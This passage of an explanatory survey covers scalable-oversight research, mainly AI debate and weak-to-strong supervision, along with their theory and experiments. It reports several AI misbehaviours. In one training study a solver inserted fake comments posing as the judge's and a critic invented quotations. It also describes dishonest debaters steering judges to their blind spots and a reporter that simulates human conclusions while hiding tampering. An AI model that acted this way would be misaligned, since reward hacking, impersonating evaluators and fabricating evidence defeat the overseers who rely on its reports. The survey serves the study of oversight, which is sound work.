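They concluded that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is a minimum that applies whenever the answer depends on every bit of the input. If the judge's own check would need a circuit of n² gates, where n is the number of input bits, their formula allows up to 43 queries. That is still very few, but it counts the bits queried, not the time a person would need to understand them.

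The difference between 20 queries and 922 comes mostly from different assumptions about Bob. In the February result, Bob always knows where the mistake is and the judge only has to confirm it, whereas in the October result he may have no better way to find it than to ask for human judgments.

### Learning as well as certifying

All these protocols are meant for training, but their guarantees assume that the debaters already play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argued that theorists should also ask whether debaters can learn to play well from a judge's verdicts. Training may never find a winning argument, even if one exists. In their view, AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people haven't than through computing power.

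In one model of debate, a proposer answers a series of questions and a responder argues against each answer. Neither knows in advance which arguments the judge will accept. Both see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers.

Lechner and colleagues found that the usual goal of winning as often as possible can fail. A responder facing a proposer with an unanswerable argument loses whatever it does, so if responders are judged by their worst case, one that always gives in is as good as any other. In one example, the proposer has a one in four chance of beginning with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and a responder that gives in lets it repeat that answer forever. Training the responder to win the debates it could have won solves the problem in this example.

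They also constructed a case in which opposed debaters can get half the questions wrong no matter how long they debate, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training, but their cooperating debaters share the goal of giving true answers, which a developer can't directly reward without knowing those answers. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

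Their most worrying result is that wrong verdicts can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes over a long run. In debate, there are some problems that cooperating debaters could learn with at most d mistakes, but on which they will make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore train a model that is wrong much more often.

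### Judges who make the same mistakes every time

The guarantees for the earlier protocols assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. So at best they show that a debate reaches the conclusion that the judge's answers imply. The effect of wrong answers depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic.

A ten-round debate can narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step, which the judge checks. If every step is true and the judge errs at random on 1% of steps, the judge will wrongly reject about 1% of such arguments. But if the judge is always wrong about a particular 1% of steps, scattered at random, the argument will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 30,000. A dishonest Bob who knows which steps these are can steer the debate to one of them, so a judge who is right about 99% of steps could decide almost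 every such debate wrongly.

Real judges have predictable weaknesses. Irving and colleagues were concerned about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most human judges sided with the debater who exploited a bias. Developers may make the problem worse by trying to save human time. Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. Over thousands of rounds of training, the debaters could discover any mistakes that this model makes consistently.

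Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies, including training judges, giving more weight to the better ones and taking a majority vote among several. Voudouris and colleagues developed the last idea in 2026. They showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that diverse juries might reduce this risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

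Juries help a great deal if their members have different blind spots. If each juror is always wrong about their own random 1% of steps, the majority of a three-person jury is wrong about only 0.03% of them. In an argument of 1,024 steps, the chance that Bob can find a step that fools the majority falls from near certainty with one juror to about 26% with three and 1% with five. But an argument with a million steps would still contain about ten that fool a majority of five jurors, so longer arguments need larger juries.

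If all the jurors have the same blind spots, adding more of them changes nothing. Most real juries will be somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses a formula for how much the errors of a jury of K members vary when each is wrong with probability ε and any two members' errors have correlation r:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

When the correlation between jurors is r = 0.5, twelve jurors reduce this variation by less than two independent jurors would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 or more for juries of copies of one small language model, and at that level adding any number of jurors reduces the variation only slightly compared with using one judge.

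Voudouris and colleagues left open whether jurors should discuss a debate before they vote. Discussion helped people with the selection task, but a persuasive juror who is mistaken could convince the rest, and the jury would then lose the independence that made it useful.

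## What experiments with debate have found

To test debate with today's models, researchers need judges who are weaker than the debaters in some way. Some experiments give a text to the debaters but hide it from the judges, while others use judges with less ability or knowledge than the debaters. Debate has worked much better in the experiments with a hidden text.

### Judges who have not read the story

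The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that was also used in the first sandwiching experiment. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

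Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes a set-up in which the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge never sees. They can quote passages, and the judge knows the quotations are genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one debater argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy stands in for RLHF when nobody points out the model's mistakes. Because the assigned answer is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, the same as guessing. Debates between skilled people helped the judges, but debates between GPT-4 debaters did not.

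A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported good results from language models. The debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on the hard questions in this set, so debate brought the human judges close to that level.

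More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In debate, persuasiveness helped a model more when it was defending the right answer. This makes sense if the story contains a passage that settles the question, because showing that passage to the judge helps only the honest debater.

However, these judges lacked only information, which a quotation could supply. Anyone who had read the story could have answered without a debate. An overseer of a more capable AI system may see an entire proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Experiments in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is less able than they are are therefore closer to the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

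### Judges who see everything but understand less

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024 on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Some sets came with an article the judge could not see. Others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge.

Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every set of questions. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A harder comparison is with a judge who answers the question alone. Debate improved on that when the article was hidden from the judge, but on the other questions it gave a weak judge little or no advantage.

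The researchers also let the model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were just as convinced when the model chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debate, they accepted its right choices slightly less often but rejected its wrong ones much more often. This trade-off is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps such a judge. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model reads everything and decides whether the solution is right. In their form of consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution rather than an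 assigned one.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%. The table shows how much debate added to this score for five pairs of models. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself rather than just summarising what the other models wrote.

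| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
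| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this, even though it could solve more of the problems than the judge could.

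The judges in those two pairs also checked less after a critic had spoken. Suppose a critic writes that a program fails when the input is an empty list. The judge can check this by tracing the program with that input. Otherwise, the judge knows only that two models disagree, and is in the same position as Goldman's novice facing two experts.

With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these two explanations from each other or from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems in June and described the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge. A comment on the paper also suggested that each critic might miss the same errors as its judge because both came from the same family of models, and that a critic from another family might find different ones.

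Debate helped mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals. A failing input is small enough for a judge to check, so these tasks may not have needed a longer debate.

### People judging unfamiliar science

In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used both human and AI judges and hid no text from either. Across the experiment's five versions, 507 people took part. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

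Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. After reading three rounds of debate, they chose between the specific statements again.

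The researchers wanted about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief, so that they could measure how often debate changed a wrong belief to a correct one and how often it did the reverse. The samples were already fairly balanced, and the researchers corrected any imbalance by randomly removing responses from the larger group.

Ninety-two people each answered a question before and after reading a debate, and the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

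A score of 57.6% is low when guessing would give 50%. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the score alone doesn't show that people who have read a debate do better than chance. The evidence that scores improved is much stronger, because the judges began below 50%.

Their changes of mind are more informative than their final scores. These counts follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report:

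| | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

People in consultancy abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often, as they would if they just followed a consultant who was wrong half the time. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People who read a debate were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, so the arguments must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

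The debate group's low starting score can't explain why so few of its members gave up a right answer, which partly answers an objection to the headline result. The group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and more of its members held the wrong general belief (49%, against 40% in consultancy). The two groups' final scores differ by less than nine points, a difference that could easily arise by chance with samples of this size.

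The overall score of 57.6% depends on the study's balance between judges who began with the right general belief and those who began with the wrong one. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% in the first group and from 20.0% to 44.4% in the second. With the same results in each group, the overall score would be about 65% if 80% of judges had started with the right belief, and about 50% if only 20% had. The 57.6% figure therefore does not estimate how accurate people would be on scientific questions in general. On questions where most people start out mistaken, debate may correct many of them and still leave the majority wrong.

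The scores were probably also lower because the questions depended on facts that readers couldn't check. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A reader who has never heard of Concorde can't settle this by reasoning, and the rules forbade looking anything up. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could read verified quotations, and they reached 88% accuracy. That experiment differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people would judge debates better with access to sources.

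The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but did not ask specialists to check them, and most of the questions required knowledge more than reasoning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people could judge a debate over a long proof or a research plan.

Salman Rahman and colleagues ran a similar study in 2025, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people often have firm opinions. They also compared judges with mainstream beliefs to sceptical ones, and debate did better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues found larger gains among human judges, but their judges were less accurate to begin with. Carro's team had chosen obscure topics partly because they expected debate to work better on people with weaker opinions, but the two studies differ too much to confirm this. For instance, each person in the 2026 study judged only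 one debate, so an earlier debate could not affect a later judgment.

### Why the AI judges did worse

The AI judges in the same study gained less, and some did worse after a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so an honest debater could add little, while a dishonest one could make their judgments much worse. To make the comparison with people fairer, the researchers also instructed models to start from a true or false general belief. Under those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed.

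Being told to believe something false is different from being honestly mistaken. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have found the debate unconvincing or just been following the first part of the instruction. The study gives good reason to test an AI judge before relying on it, but it is weaker evidence that people are generally better than AI models at judging debates.

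### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and combined each group's answers. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to the answers of more confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people.

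Voting can't add much when each judge is only slightly better than chance. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority will be right about 61% of the time. Voting also favours whatever most of the group already believed. With weighted votes, accuracy was 86.1% in groups where most members started with the right general belief, but only 44.4% in groups where most started with the wrong one.

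Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy here, unlike in Koriat's experiments on questions that most people get wrong. After a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time. They made up only 28% of the judges, so an overseer who accepted only such verdicts would need another way to decide most questions.

Talking to other judges did not help. Small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion had helped the Swiss students much more, but a student who had solved their logic problem could demonstrate the answer to the others, which nobody in these groups could do for a question about American aviation policy in the 1970s.

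Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on how different the judges were. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1% after they discussed the debate, a small drop that could be due to chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had instructions to adopt different personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the gain. Requiring three copies of Sonnet to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, a lone judge with the right answer changed its answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong one.

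### How success changes as the gap grows

In a 2025 study, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well oversight works as the overseen system gets stronger. They used four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a hunt for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded less often in all four as the capability gap between overseer and system grew, but debate had the highest success rate at any fixed gap.

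The study measured gaps in Elo points, the scale that ranks chess players. If two players have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A player who is 400 points stronger should therefore win ten games out of eleven.

The study's success rates are for nested oversight, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Dividing a large gap in ability into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail.

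The debating experiments had more mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found the same to a smaller degree. In both studies, the honest and dishonest debaters became stronger together. But debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one can't assess their arguments.

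### Training models to debate

In these experiments the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training them on those verdicts is a much harder test of the judge, because it can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success in 2024, on QuALITY questions with assigned answers.

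*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test on difficult mathematics problems with no hidden text. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model takes the place of the human rater. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the model in training was a version of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

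In the version without debate, a model playing Alice wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

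That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. So debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The judge alone could solve only 66.7% of the problems, but even without debate Alice had passed that level before her accuracy fell. It matters more that her accuracy stayed high with debate, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to drop and so can't know when to stop training.

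But Bob did not become a reliable critic. In one version his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he rarely did so by the end of training because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's work. He found some real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early trials with no word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

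When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply offset much of the damage. Even so, Alice's solutions could improve while Bob was bluffing. That might be acceptable to a developer who will use only the solutions, but not to someone who hopes to learn what is wrong with a solution from Bob's critiques.

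In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. Bob improved slowly, but learned to recognise correct solutions well when trained to do only that. Convincing a weaker judge of the truth was apparently harder for Bob than recognising it.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller open models. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy in mathematics rose there too, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers had to limit how much it could reason. It also trained on easier problems, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

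Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to learn. Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the most successful. Improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. But in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic. If fixed critics are enough, debate helps mostly by giving the judge a second opinion, and competition between the debaters matters less than the theory suggests.

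All these training experiments used tasks with answers that researchers could check, because otherwise they could not have measured reward hacking. Developers most need a method like debate for tasks without a definite answer, where Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

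## Weak-to-strong supervision: training on judgments from a weaker overseer

Critique, amplification and debate are all meant to make the overseer's judgments more accurate. Weak-to-strong supervision instead trains a strong model on judgments that may contain many mistakes, in the hope that the model will still learn the right thing because it already has most of the knowledge it needs.

Suppose an amateur sorts a hundred photographs of trees into oaks and beeches, gets fifteen wrong, and gives both piles to a botanist without explaining them. The botanist will probably realise that one pile is meant to be oaks, and will then sort the next hundred better than the amateur could. The amateur has shown the botanist which of many possible distinctions to make, but has taught the botanist nothing about trees. Similarly, a language model trained on a lot of code may be able to tell working programs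 from broken ones before anyone asks it to.

### A small model teaching a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI in experiments they first released in 2023. A small language model took the place of the human overseer. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
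2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score was the ceiling.

They called the student's tendency to outperform its supervisor *weak-to-strong generalization*, and measured it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

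If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 78%, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, about subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of it when the supervisor was not much weaker, but almost none with the weakest supervisors.

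The worst results were in reward modelling, where the student predicted which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three to real oversight, since RLHF uses a reward model to train other models on people's judgments. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without improvements, RLHF may work poorly on models that surpass people.

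They found a different partial remedy for each task. In chess, it helped to use a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling puzzles for the next. In reward modelling, it helped to train the student on the conversations first, without the human ratings. For the language questions they changed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, to a mixture of two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × (disagreement with the supervisor's label) + α × (disagreement with the student's own answer)

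Suppose the supervisor's label is "no" and the student is 90% confident in "yes". If α is 0, training pushes the student's confidence in "yes" towards zero. If α is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 75%, so the student's confidence falls but its answer is still "yes".

With this *confidence loss*, the median PGR for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model then performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. But this loss can entrench the student's own mistakes. It made little difference or hurt performance on some sets of questions, and when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor.

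### Scattered mistakes and systematic ones

The leap-year program from the discussion of AI critics helps explain why a student can outperform its supervisor, and why it sometimes doesn't. Two supervisors label each year from 1601 to 2000 as a leap year or not. One thinks every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, so it mislabels 1700, 1800 and 1900. The other knows the full rule but makes mistakes on 1623, 1788 and 1954. Each is right about 397 of the 400 years.

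Suppose the student already knows the real rule. That rule fits 397 of the careless supervisor's 400 labels, and the student could fit the other three only by memorising them. The student will therefore probably learn to apply the real rule and outperform the supervisor. But the simple rule "divisible by 4" fits all 400 of the ignorant supervisor's labels, so training on those favours it over the real rule.

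Burns and colleagues saw students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some wrong answers. Students began to fit these mistakes before finishing their first pass through the training examples. Stopping training earlier would have made them more accurate, but the researchers needed the correct labels to know when to stop. Somewhat reassuringly, larger students copied their supervisors less.

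The experiments also gave some direct evidence that weak labels draw out knowledge a student model already has. A *linear probe* predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. A probe fitted with correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original large model and 78% after that model had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% when the whole model was trained on correct labels. So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to predict from the student's activations.

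More labels from the same supervisor may not help. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of models trained on another model's predictions of text, found that large students outperformed smaller teachers only when the amount of training text was limited. With enough text, the students ended up no better than their teachers. A student trained on the teacher's predictions for nearly every kind of text can learn to copy everything the teacher does, including its mistakes.

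A student can also gain more from a supervisor that knows different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by training on labels that are only 70% accurate. If the two models' mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88 questions out of 100 (1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88), which leaves room for the student to improve. If the student is right only where the supervisor is also right, the figure is only 70. The researchers tested twelve pairs of models and found larger gains when the two models shared less knowledge. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for developers who hope to use AI models as supervisors.

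Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can beat its teacher in some simple models. Two of the mechanisms they found involve *regularization*, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. A teacher with too small a penalty picks up random noise, and a student with a larger one can smooth some of it out. A student can also beat its teacher if its penalty suits the problem better. In the third mechanism, the student learns the easy features of the task from the teacher and supplies the harder ones from its own earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a similar account, in which weak labels draw out features the student already has. These proofs explain how the effect can arise, but they can't predict how large it will be in a particular language model.

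### When the supervisor is a person

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors. The first is that GPT-4 had no special practice at imitating small models, whereas developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing. A future model may be extremely good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Such a model would learn human mistakes as easily as a simple rule like "divisible by 4", and training on human labels might just teach it to reproduce human judgments.

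They were also concerned that GPT-4's training text already included human writing about many of the test questions. People can't write down knowledge they don't have, so such knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model. To test this, the researchers used image models trained on unlabeled pictures, which couldn't have seen the answers. With an older image model as supervisor, simple probes on these models still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap. That partly answers the second concern but not the first.

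*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already analysed the problem of imitation. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted footage looks best to people. But the footage would look equally good if a thief had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such footage correctly, the system must have taken the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside it.

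The developer therefore trains an extra part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training might produce either a *direct translator*, which works out the answer from the system's internal model of the vault, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both answer "yes" if the diamond is safe and looks safe, but if a convincing fake has replaced it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator still answers "yes".

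Human labels don't reliably favour the direct translator, because people judge by what they can see. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get five wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those five labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Even with perfect labels, both reporters would fit equally well, and the labels would give no reason to expect one over the other.

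The Center later held a prize competition for solutions. One idea relied on the fact that a human simulator ignores anything a person can't see. If the system's internal state changes from "the diamond is safe" to "a fake has replaced it" while the footage stays the same, only the direct translator changes its answer. The developer could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the internal state. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation consistent with the footage, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary without revealing what had happened to the diamond.

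Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and did not claim that ordinary training would always produce a human simulator. They thought direct translation might be the most natural way for a model to answer, since the model already has to understand the situation to make its predictions.

### Training on easy cases to handle hard ones

The simplest strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered was to train the reporter only on cases where people could be sure what had happened, and hope it would stay honest in harder ones. Other researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. For example, an overseer might carefully mark short proofs and hope the model learns to judge long ones. The labels are correct, but they come from unusually simple cases.

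Experiments on whether ability carries over in this way have had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training on small problems that could each be drawn as a graph with at most fourteen points and connecting lines in total. Every training method except plain fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, also improved performance on larger problems.

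But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited improvement on hard questions after training on easy ones, and less as the difference in difficulty grew. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but training on easy problems did not improve performance on hard ones in the same way.

The graph problems may have been a favourable case because the larger ones needed the same procedure with more steps. Harder questions in medicine or physics often require an idea that easier ones don't. This seriously limits oversight, because people most need help with the questions furthest from any they can label confidently.

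### Weak supervision of long reasoning

Burns and colleagues mostly trained their students on short answers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports experiments in which a small teacher wrote long solutions to mathematics problems and a larger student learned to imitate them. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which small models imitate stronger ones. In one case, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 7 billion.

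| Model | Score on MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% |
| Student trained on all of the teacher's solutions | 71.2% |
| Student trained only on solutions with the right final answer | 79.0% |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning on known answers | 80.2% |

In the paper's most prominent result, weak supervision recovered 94% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained by reinforcement learning. That figure depends on discarding every solution with a wrong final answer, which requires an answer key. Without the key, the share recovered is (71.2 − 59.0)/(80.2 − 59.0), or 58%. The teacher had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, so even the 58% depends partly on correct labels.

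Another result shows how PGR and similar measures can be misleading. A teacher with 0.5 billion parameters scored 32.2%, and training on all of its solutions lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The share of the gap recovered was still 41%, because it is calculated from the teacher's score and doesn't account for what the student could already do. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of such existing ability in the very largest models. Showing these models a few correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them on weak labels, although training with the confidence loss was generally better.

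Reinforcement learning supervises a model with rewards rather than solutions, and the model normally earns a reward when its final answer matches a known one. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many of the rewards are wrong by replacing some of the known answers with incorrect ones. They compared two families of models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen models had much more training in mathematics and coped well with wrong answers in that subject. Once half of the problems had wrong answers, Llama models did worse at mathematics, and Qwen models did worse on graph problems, which were less familiar to them. Llama's rewards during training rose about as much with wrong answers as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the answers.

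After training on eight mathematics problems, one small Qwen model gained about 30 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 11 for a Llama model. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so most of Qwen's improvement probably came from abilities it already had.

Rahman and colleagues found that the models that learned poorly often reached correct answers through steps that did not support those answers. When they first trained a Llama model on step-by-step reasoning, it could then learn from scarce and unreliable rewards. Training it only on finished solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Weak supervision therefore seems to depend heavily on what a model has already learned, and may work worst on subjects that are new to it.

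### Doing without the overseer's labels

If a strong model has already learned the right distinction, the developer may not need an overseer's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training examples by looking for labels that fit together.

Suppose the model has to label proposed solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. The method starts with a handful of random labels. It then picks another solution, asks the model which label is more likely given all the others, and corrects any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled true. Each set of labels receives a score:

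score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the others) − (number of contradictions)

The method keeps a new label if it raises the score. Early in the search, it may also keep one that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Contradictions must lower the score because otherwise the model could label every solution "true", which would make each label perfectly predictable from the rest.

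Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels at judging mathematics and recognising common misconceptions. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels. It scored about as well overall as a version trained with them, doing better at conversation and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model used for Claude Opus 4, so they don't directly show how people would have rated the two assistants.

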